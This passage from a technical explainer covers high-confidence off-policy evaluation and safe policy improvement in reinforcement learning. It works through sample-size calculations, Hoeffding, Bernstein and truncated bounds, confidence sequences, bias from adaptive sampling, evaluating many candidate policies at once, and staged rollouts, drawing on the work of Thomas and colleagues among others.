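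$$\underline V^{\pi} > V^{\pi_0} \quad\text{and}\quad \overline V_{\text{cost}}^{\pi} \le d,$$

where d is the highest acceptable cost. With δ = 0.05 for each bound, a policy that fails either requirement has at most a 5 per cent chance of approval, because it would have to pass the very test it should fail. The baseline's value usually comes from long logs, so the calculations below treat it as known unless they say otherwise.

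### How many samples a decision takes

If the estimate is roughly normally distributed, its 95 per cent lower bound is the estimate minus $1.645\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, where σ² is the variance per sample. To certify a gain of 0.03 over the baseline, the engineer needs $(1.645\,\sigma/0.03)^2$ samples, which is about 3,000 when the variance is 1 and about 300 when it is 0.1. The earlier example with a quiet and a noisy action had almost these variances, 1.01 under the target policy and 0.102 under the best allocation.

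These figures assume that the estimated gain equals 0.03. If the true gain is 0.03, the estimate is lower about half the time, and the test then rejects a policy that should pass. The probability of passing such a policy is the test's power. For 80 per cent power, the engineer replaces 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842 in the formula.

| Power if the true gain is 0.03 | Samples at variance 1 | Samples at variance 0.1 |
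|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,010 | 301 |
| 80% | 6,870 | 687 |
| 90% | 9,520 | 952 |

If the engineer also has to measure the baseline, and its rewards vary as much as the target's, each policy needs twice as many samples, which quadruples the total. SEPEC minimises the variance of the estimated difference because, as Wan and colleagues point out, that variance is closely related to the power of this test.

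The cost requirement can take longer to check than the gain. In the server room, the target beats the baseline by 1.5, and the certainty-equivalence estimate of that gain has a variance of 6.25 per episode. About 17 episodes would give 80 per cent power, although the normal approximation is unreliable for so few. Suppose the cost limit is 3.2 and the engineer knows every cost in the table but not the probability that the room warms up. The target's true cost is 3 and its estimate has a variance of 2 per episode, so 80 per cent power takes about 309 episodes. With a limit of exactly 3, the target would pass only 5 per cent of the time, however many episodes the engineer ran. For the target to have an 80 per cent chance of passing both requirements, the engineer needs about 90 per cent power on each.

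### Three kinds of bound

Concentration inequalities hold for any distribution whose range is known. For observations $X_1,\dots,X_n$ between 0 and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives the lower bound

$$\bar X - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the sample variance $\hat\sigma^2$:

$$\bar X - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

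Here the range is divided by n instead of √n, so its effect shrinks faster as n grows. The next table shows how many samples each method needs to certify an estimated gain of 0.03 when the variance is 0.1.

| Method | Range 1 | Range 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 301 | 301 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1,330 | 4,870 |
| Hoeffding | 1,660 | 166,000 |

Importance weights can make the range of possible weighted returns enormous. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas and colleagues estimated a policy's value on a 20-step version of the mountain-car problem, using 100,000 episodes from another policy. They scaled rewards so that the true value had to lie between 0 and 1, and the average weighted return was 0.191. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest observed was about 316.

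Their solution is to replace every weighted return above a threshold c with c, then apply the empirical Bernstein inequality with c as the range. Capping the returns cannot raise their mean, so the result is still a valid lower bound. The bound is loose if c is so high that the range term dominates or so low that the mean drops too far. They use a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to calculate the bound, because the inequality requires c to be independent of the data it is applied to.

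| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality, which depends on the largest value observed | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

They also tested the method on a simulator of online advertising, fitted to data from a large company's website. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per 20-step episode and the new one 0.086. With data from the old policy only, the method needed 2 million episodes to show an improvement with 95 per cent confidence. If clicks are nearly independent, running the new policy for about 5,900 episodes would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, under the normal approximation. Reusing logs took hundreds of times more data, partly because of the importance weights and the cautious bound. Collecting that much data was still practical for a site with several hundred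 thousand visitors a day, and no user had to see an untested policy.

**Approximate bounds.** Student's t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the data with replacement and uses the spread of their averages. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues compared both with the truncated bound on simulated data with a long upper tail, using 20 to 2,000 observations and 100,000 repetitions. A 95 per cent lower bound should be wrong 5 per cent of the time. The truncated bound was never wrong, so it was much too cautious. The t-test's error rate was below 5 per cent on small samples and approached 5 per cent as they grew. The error rate of a bootstrap that corrects for skew stayed near 5 per cent at all sample sizes.

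*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) proposes two more ways to approximate a lower bound, for settings where data are scarce, such as robotics.

The t-test was conservative here because the rare extreme values were high. A sample that misses them has a low average, and one that includes them has a high average but also a large standard error. If the rare values are large losses, a sample that misses them has too high an average, which makes the lower bound too high. The bootstrap cannot correct this because it only resamples the observed data.

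Upper bounds on cost have the same problem, since harm often has a long upper tail. The engineer can avoid it by converting cost to a nonnegative safety value, as in the earlier section on safety requirements, and calculating a truncated lower bound on that value. This also helps when the data lack some of the target's actions. Thomas and colleagues prove that importance sampling of nonnegative returns then underestimates on average, so a lower bound remains valid. With unlimited logs from the server room's baseline, importance sampling estimates the target's cost as 0.5, far below the true 3. Applied to the safety value 12 minus cost, it gives 2.5, which implies a cost of at most 9.5. That bound is correct but too loose to justify approving anything, which is appropriate because the logs never contain low fan.

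### Checking the results repeatedly

An engineer who checks the results repeatedly during a test, and stops as soon as the target policy passes, is more likely to approve a bad policy by chance. For a target exactly as good as the baseline, ten equally spaced checks at the 95 per cent level raise the chance of a false approval from 5 to about 17 per cent. With unlimited checks, such a target is certain to pass eventually. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) describes this as a major drawback of ordinary confidence intervals, which are valid only at sample sizes chosen in advance.

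A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the engineer can stop at any time. A simple way to build one is to check only each time the sample size doubles and allow an error probability of δ/(j(j+1)) at check j. These probabilities add up to at most δ, however many checks there are. The table starts at 100 samples and assumes a variance of 1 and normally distributed averages.

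| Samples | Estimated gain needed, single check | Estimated gain needed, confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.164 | 0.196 |
| 400 | 0.082 | 0.132 |
| 3,200 | 0.029 | 0.054 |
| 12,800 | 0.015 | 0.028 |

Certifying an estimated gain of 0.03 now takes 12,800 samples instead of about 3,000. But if the estimated gain is 0.15, the test can stop after 400 samples. Stopping early also limits the harm when the test itself is risky.

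*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) uses betting to build sequences for contextual bandits, which are one-step problems where the best action depends on the situation. To see how this works, suppose the engineer starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the target is better than the baseline. After each nonnegative observation $X_k$, the wealth is

$$W_k = W_{k-1}\big(1+\lambda_k(X_k - V^{\pi_0})\big), \qquad 0\le\lambda_k\le 1/V^{\pi_0},$$

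where the engineer chooses the stake $\lambda_k$ before seeing $X_k$. If the target is no better than the baseline, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the engineer approves the target once the wealth reaches 20.

For example, suppose each observation is a success or a failure, and the success rate is 0.5 under the baseline and 0.6 under the target. A stake of 0.4 multiplies the wealth by 1.2 after a success and by 0.8 after a failure. The wealth then takes about 149 observations on average to reach 20, roughly as many as a fixed test needs for 80 per cent power. But 0.4 is the best stake only if the target's success rate is 0.6, and the engineer doesn't know that rate beforehand.

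The bets stay fair even if the collector keeps changing the behaviour policy, as long as each importance-weighted return has the right mean given the past. An engineer could therefore treat each episode of a longer problem as one observation, though long horizons would make the weights extreme again. The doubling scheme suits certainty equivalence better, because certainty equivalence pools all the data into one table rather than producing separate observations.

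### When the results decide how much to sample

Methods such as *ReVar* take more samples of an action when its rewards look noisy. This can bias the action's average even if every individual reward is recorded correctly. Let T be the number of samples an action ends up with and $\bar X_T$ their average. Each sample has mean μ at the moment the collector decides to take it, so the expected total is μ times the expected number of samples. Rearranging this gives

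$$\mathbb E[\bar X_T]-\mu = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(T,\bar X_T)}{\mathbb E[T]}.$$

The average is therefore too low if the action tends to get more samples when its results look good, and too high if it gets more when they look bad.

For Gaussian rewards, the sample mean is independent of the sample variances calculated along the way. If the allocation depends only on these variances, the covariance is zero and the average is unbiased. Skewed rewards don't have this property. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The collector samples it twice, stops if the results match, and takes eight more samples if they differ.

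| First two results | Probability | Expected final average |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Different | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Both 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

The expected average is 0.042, less than half the true mean of 0.1. If the action gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, the same rule would be unbiased, because overestimates and underestimates would cancel out.

Here the rare result was a gain, so the estimate was too low. In the earlier example the rare result was a loss, so the estimate was too high, which favours approval. A collector that abandons an action once it looks harmful may instead reject a good policy. It overestimates the harm because it stops when the average cost is high by chance and never gathers the data to correct that average.

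One remedy is to use a pilot only to choose the sample sizes, then calculate the final estimate from new data. This discards the pilot's rewards, but a small pilot is often enough because the MSE isn't very sensitive to the exact split. Another is to choose actions at random with known probabilities and use importance sampling, but this isn't possible with *ReVar* because it chooses actions deterministically. The engineer can also simulate the whole procedure to see how large the bias might be.

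### Several candidates at once

Testing several candidates makes a false approval more likely. If ten candidates are all exactly as good as the baseline and their estimates have independent errors, the chance that at least one passes a 5 per cent test is 40 per cent. The candidate with the highest estimate will appear better than it is by 1.54 standard errors on average.

Thomas and colleagues avoid this by using a fifth of the data to choose one candidate and the rest to test it. An engineer who wants to test every candidate can instead divide δ by the number of candidates. For a true gain of 0.03, a variance of 1 and 80 per cent power, this raises the required sample size from 6,870 to about 13,000 for ten candidates and 19,000 for a hundred. The increase is modest if all the candidates can share the same data.

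Sharing data between candidates works best when they often take the same actions. Suppose a one-state problem has three actions, each with a reward variance of 1. One candidate chooses evenly between actions 1 and 2, and the other between actions 1 and 3. With certainty equivalence, testing them separately takes 2n samples if each needs n. If the collector takes action 1 41 per cent of the time and each of the other two 29 per cent of the time, a shared dataset of 1.46n samples estimates both candidates' values as accurately as the separate tests.

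*Multiple-policy Evaluation via Density Estimation* (Chen, Pacchiano and Paschalidis, 2024) extends this to tabular MDPs with unknown transitions. Its algorithm, CAESAR, first estimates how often policies visit each state–action pair, to within about 25 per cent, ignoring pairs so rare that leaving them out changes no policy's value by more than ε/2. The number of episodes this phase needs grows only as 1/ε. CAESAR then solves a convex problem to find a mixture of policies that covers all the candidates well. Finally, it collects data from that mixture, learns the ratio of each candidate's occupancies to the mixture's, and uses these ratios to reweight the rewards.

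Ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, the number of episodes is

$$\frac{L^4}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\max_k\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_t^{\pi^k}(s,a)^2}{\mu_t(s,a)},$$

where $\mu_t$ is the mixture's occupancy at step t. The inner sum is the coverage term from the variance formula for one policy. The whole expression is at most $L^5SA/\varepsilon^2$, however many candidates there are.

The factor of $L^4$ is a serious weakness. With ten steps, ten states, two actions and ε = 1, the last bound is 2 million episodes, compared with about 2,000 for evaluating one policy under the earlier bound for evenly spread data. By these formulas, which leave out constants, CAESAR needs fewer episodes than evaluating each candidate separately only when there are more than 1,000 candidates. The algorithm may do much better than its bound. The researchers attribute the factor to errors that accumulate from step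 to step and conjecture that $L^2$ is possible.

Russo and Pacchiano (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation*, consider several deterministic target policies, each with its own set of known reward functions, in an MDP with unknown transitions. Episodes don't end, and a reward t steps in the future is weighted by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma < 1$. The collector chooses when to stop, and must estimate the value of each policy under each of its reward functions to within ε from every starting state.

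Their lower bound on the number of samples is derived from the other models that could be mistaken for the true one. A model is confusing if it changes the value of some policy by more than 2ε under some reward. The collector can't stop until the data have ruled out every confusing model, and the one most similar to the true model takes longest. The best way to collect data therefore maximises the information each step provides for ruling out whichever confusing model is hardest to rule out.

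This problem is hard to solve because the set of confusing models may not be convex. In their example, a transition probability of 0.5 has confusing alternatives at 0.41 and 0.56, but the average of those two is too close to 0.5 to be confusing. So they minimise a convex upper bound instead:

$$U(\omega)=\max_{\pi,r,s}\ \frac{\gamma^2\rho(s)^2}{4\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2\,\omega(s,\pi(s))}.$$

Here ω(s,a) is the share of time spent on a state–action pair, and ρ(s) is the largest difference between any state's value and the expected value of the state that follows s. A state needs many samples if an error in its transitions could change the value a lot. If two states have ρ equal to 3 and 1 and the collector can visit them freely, the best split is 90 to 10. Minimising the sum of the two terms instead of their maximum would give 75 to 25, because the maximum puts more weight on the worst case.

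Their algorithm, MR-NaS, estimates the transitions, computes the best ω for that estimate, and follows the resulting policy with a little random exploration. It repeats this after every step and stops when the data meet a threshold based on U. As δ becomes small, the expected number of samples is at most $4U^*\ln(1/\delta)$, where U* is the minimum of U. Russo and Pacchiano describe this as optimal up to a constant, but leave open how far U* can exceed the true lower bound.

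MR-NaS was tested on four small tabular problems, with three random target policies per run and 30 runs. It was accurate on all four, while two earlier adaptive methods had mixed results. One of these, GVFExplorer, chooses actions without accounting for how they affect later visits, and it did worse where random behaviour seldom reaches the rewards.

**One-step problems with features.** *Explore Once, Evaluate Many* (Dragazis, Chen and Pacchiano, 2026) studies contextual bandits whose average reward is linear in d known features. Its motivating case is a clinician choosing among several models that recommend treatments. The clinician can easily ask each model what it would do with a patient's record, so the quantity to limit is the number of treatments given. The paper's algorithm, PRISMA, uses these queries to find the mixture of candidates that minimises the largest uncertainty, then fits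 one reward model to the data from that mixture. The number of treatments grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and at most linearly with d. At δ = 0.05, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the main logarithmic factor by about 77 per cent.

None of these three methods includes a safety constraint. PRISMA runs only the candidates themselves, so its expected harm is at most that of the most harmful one. CAESAR's first phase covers all deterministic policies, including dangerous ones. MR-NaS keeps trying every action and assumes that the collector can get from any state to any other, which is false if an action can destroy the equipment. If the transitions and costs are known, the engineer can add a safety floor to the convex program for several targets, just as for one. Otherwise, the exploration must also be safe.

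### Rolling out in stages

In a staged rollout, the candidate handles a small share of episodes at first and a larger share after each successful check. The earlier formula for alternating with the baseline gives the largest share that the cumulative floor allows. If the baseline's safety value is 10, α = 0.1 and the candidate's safety value is at least v, the largest share is 1/(10 − v).

| Lower bound on the candidate's safety value | Largest share of episodes |
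|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 9 | 100% |

Suppose the candidate's measured safety value is 9.5, with a standard deviation of 5 per episode, and the engineer checks only for bounds of 8 and 9, each at 97.5 per cent confidence. The bound of 8 takes 43 candidate episodes, or 430 episodes in total if the candidate runs 10 per cent of them. The bound of 9 takes 342 more candidate episodes, or another 684 episodes in total at a share of 50 per cent. The rollout therefore reaches full deployment after about 1,100 episodes, compared with about 3,850 if the share had stayed at 10 per cent.

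Thomas and colleagues describe a staged deployment in their advertising simulator. After 2 million episodes of the old policy, the lower bound on the new policy's performance was 0.077, barely above the old policy's 0.0765. A gain that small might not justify the overhead of switching, so they collected 3 million more episodes, which raised the bound to 0.0803. They then deployed the new policy for a million episodes and calculated a new bound, which supported keeping it. Each bound had 95 per cent confidence by itself, so the chance that at least one of the three was wrong could be as high as 15 per cent.

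Users or equipment may also change during a rollout. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if the environment changes. Running the baseline in some episodes throughout the rollout gives the engineer a comparison under current conditions.

**Repeated improvement.** In each round, the same team's Daedalus algorithm runs the best policy it has approved so far, uses a fifth of the new data to find a better candidate, and tests that candidate on the rest. The chance of approving a policy below the required performance is at most δ per round, so at most kδ over k rounds. (The paper prints 2δ, which is right only for two rounds.) At δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and guarantees nothing about the whole process, unless the engineer makes δ smaller in later rounds.

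The version they recommend also reuses test data from earlier rounds. This gives each test more data, but those data have already influenced which policies ran and which candidates were proposed, so the estimates can be biased. They judged the bias to be small. In their experiments, where the allowed false approval rate was 5 per cent, the actual rate was zero in a grid and in the advertising simulator, and below 0.6 per cent in the mountain-car problem.

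Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, propose running several different approved policies in each round instead of one. They point out that running one at a time keeps the search close to where it started, because importance sampling is most precise for candidates that resemble the policy that collected the data, so those candidates pass the safety test most easily. In a four-by-four grid, they show that two policies of similar quality can choose different actions in nine states, so there may be many good policies to choose from. They report that the method improved policies quickly and safely in three test problems.

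Their theorem supports splitting samples equally among the approved policies when nobody knows which candidates will come next. But it measures how far the split could be from the ideal one, and the improvement it shows is limited. With 1,000 samples and four policies, the largest possible distance falls from 2,000 to 1,500. The ideal split would also give all candidates equal precision, but that precision could be low.

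How the engineer analyses the combined data can matter more. Suppose there are two actions and every reward is 1. One approved policy picks the first action 90 per cent of the time, another picks it 10 per cent of the time, and the engineer wants to evaluate a candidate that picks it 5 per cent of the time.

| Data | Probability used in the weights | Variance per sample |
|---|---|---|
| First policy only | That policy's | 8.03 |
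| Half from each policy | That of the policy that took the action | 4.03 |
| Half from each policy | The average of the two policies' | 0.81 |

Cohen and colleagues analyse the second method. The third uses the same data and exposes nobody to additional risk. Both methods need at least two different policies that have already passed a safety test, but before the first test there is usually only the baseline.
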